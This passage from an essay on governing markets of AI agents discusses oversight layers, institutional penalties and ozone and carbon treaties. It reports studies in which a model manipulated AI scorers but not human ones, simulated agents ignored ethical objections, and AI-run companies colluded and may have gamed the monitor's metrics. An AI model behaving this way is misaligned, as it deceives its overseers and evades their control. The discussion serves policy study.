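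Certifiers can also compete by being lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks could shop around among the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. Tomašev and colleagues want licensed auditors and insurers to compete in providing oversight, and the safety of that arrangement depends heavily on whether governments revoke the licenses of lax ones. An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an auditor because it pays for damage it failed to foresee, but this applies only to damage for which the law makes somebody liable.

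Overseers would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. They would also need AI, because there would be too many transactions for people to follow, but AI overseers have their own weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama model on documents about how to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when it expected an AI to score the reviews, and never when it expected a person.

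That leaves much for governments to do. Regulation also needs some central control over the market's infrastructure, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture this infrastructure and disable the defences or turn them against the people they protect.

They argue that several layers together could be robust if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail together in only one case out of 10,000. But competition is a reason all four could fail together. If it raised each layer's chance of failing to 50 per cent, all four would fail in one case out of 16, even if their failures were otherwise independent.

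Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align an opaque mind. This is persuasive for a market designed to be inspected. But much of the work in freight would take place inside each company, where a regulator may see only the final plan. The agents in Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancies ignored one another's ethical objections during such internal work.

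### Rules with penalties

Several proposals from 2026 rely more on institutions than on better training to control AI agents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call this institutional alignment. They compare training a model on people's ratings to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that such training can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely more on institutions with defined roles than on individual virtue. A court can function no matter who the judge, lawyers and jurors are, because everyone knows what each of them must do.

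Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems that check those of private companies and other branches of government, and companies to have systems that check the government's. For example, a labor department's system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. In freight, an AI inspector could change its checks as quickly as Ash changes its software. But if the inspector used the same model as Ash, it might miss the same problems.

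Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, rely more on penalties. They would publish rules that software can read, monitor what agents do, judge suspected violations, and impose fines or suspensions. The penalty has to outweigh the temptation, so they require

*S* > max Δ*u*,

where *S* is the penalty and Δ*u* is what an agent would gain by breaking the rule. A fish farmer gains $299 a month by disconnecting the filter, so a fine of $300 would be enough.

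This formula assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only one in ten, the fine must be more than $2,990, or about three months' income for even the most successful polluter. A farmer with no savings couldn't pay it and might take the risk, so suspension would be a more credible threat.

In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on two AI-run companies that repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Without rules, the companies tended to specialize in different products instead of competing in both. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far they had divided the market. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using six combinations of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

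| Rules | Average score | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 71% |
| A written ban | 3.0 | 69% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 24% |

Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs without rules to 5.6 per cent of runs with penalties. Fines began at 35 per cent of a company's profit for the round and could rise to all of it. A company that started competing again could earn credits towards lower penalties.

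The experiment shows that a penalty can work where an instruction fails. But the score was based on the same things the monitor checked for, specialization and market concentration, so the agents may partly have learned to keep the measured figures low. The monitor also had exact figures for each company's output, and the companies couldn't move to another market or lobby for smaller fines.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that separate parts of a system should write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. This is a sensible precaution against agents approving their own work, but the scheme would run on a platform and digital token that Ruan's own foundation promotes, so his larger claims for it need independent support.

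### Ozone and carbon

Real companies can move or lobby, and some markets extend beyond any one government's jurisdiction. The treaties on ozone and carbon dioxide show how far law can limit competition under those conditions. In both cases, companies had the same incentive to pollute as Alexander's fish farmers.

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first the treaty required richer countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996, and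 gave poorer countries more time. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The agreements on carbon dioxide have achieved much less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990.

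Law has worked better within the European Union. Since 2005, power stations and large factories there have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and their emissions have fallen by about half. Cheaper renewable energy explains part of the fall. For years, governments issued so many permits that the price was too low to change much. They also gave free permits to industries that might otherwise have moved abroad. The EU did not apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods until 2026.

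CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels. A few chemical companies made most of them, and those companies could sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation but began supporting international limits in 1986. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, and the companies that sold them had no equally profitable replacement.

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring members to restrict CFC trade with them. A country therefore couldn't easily prosper by attracting producers that others had banned. A fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Together, these measures removed most of the reward for staying out, the kind Mike got by refusing to sign the fish farmers' pact. The Kyoto and Paris agreements had no comparable trade restrictions.

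Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, and researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

The success was incomplete because many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty had restricted one kind of damage and left companies free to compete using the next cheapest method, so governments amended it again in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too.

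AI resembles both CFCs and fossil fuels. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so governments could regulate them much as they regulated CFC makers. But companies in every industry want to use those models, as they did fossil fuels. Bounded agents are an acceptable substitute for maximizing ones only if they earn nearly as much, and Drexler and Ngo disagree about whether they would. Violations would also be harder to detect than with CFCs, because air samples can't show that Ash has given an agent an endless goal. Even for CFCs, 22 years passed between the first warning and the phase-out deadline for richer countries.

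### Slow change and resilience

Governments may have more time than the speed of AI development suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but think that people and organizations will limit the pace more than the technology will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields.

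Pendleton and colleagues' warning about infrastructure suggests that some dangerous fields are moving faster than this. In freight, rules that took a government three years to write might arrive in time for automated depots but far too late for a new pricing agent. Slow change therefore helps most when companies change more slowly than regulators can respond.

Kapoor and colleagues see established institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reform. They want a wide range of defences in addition to alignment, and argue that resilience is the most neglected. A resilient freight system, for example, would keep food moving when its AI agents failed. It might have a second supplier of agents and some dispatchers who could still plan routes and answer customers themselves.

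Some resilience currently comes from the limits on what people can do. Hammond and colleagues point out that many social processes work only because not too many people use them at once. A complaints office can handle letters from villagers, but it might be overwhelmed if each villager's agent sent a thousand letters.

Competition tends to remove this kind of protection. Suppose it costs each of three freight companies 100,000 a year to keep enough dispatchers for an emergency. The model they all use fails for a week once in a hundred years, on average, and each company without dispatchers then loses 2 million. That is an expected loss of 20,000 a year, so none of the companies has a financial reason to employ them. But if all three stop, the region's shops and factories lose another 50 million, an expected loss of 500,000 a year. The region would gain by paying the 300,000 a year that dispatchers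 for all three companies would cost.

A government could require all the companies to keep dispatchers, as it requires banks to hold capital. Ash would then gain no advantage by dismissing its own, though the cost would be hardest on the smallest company.
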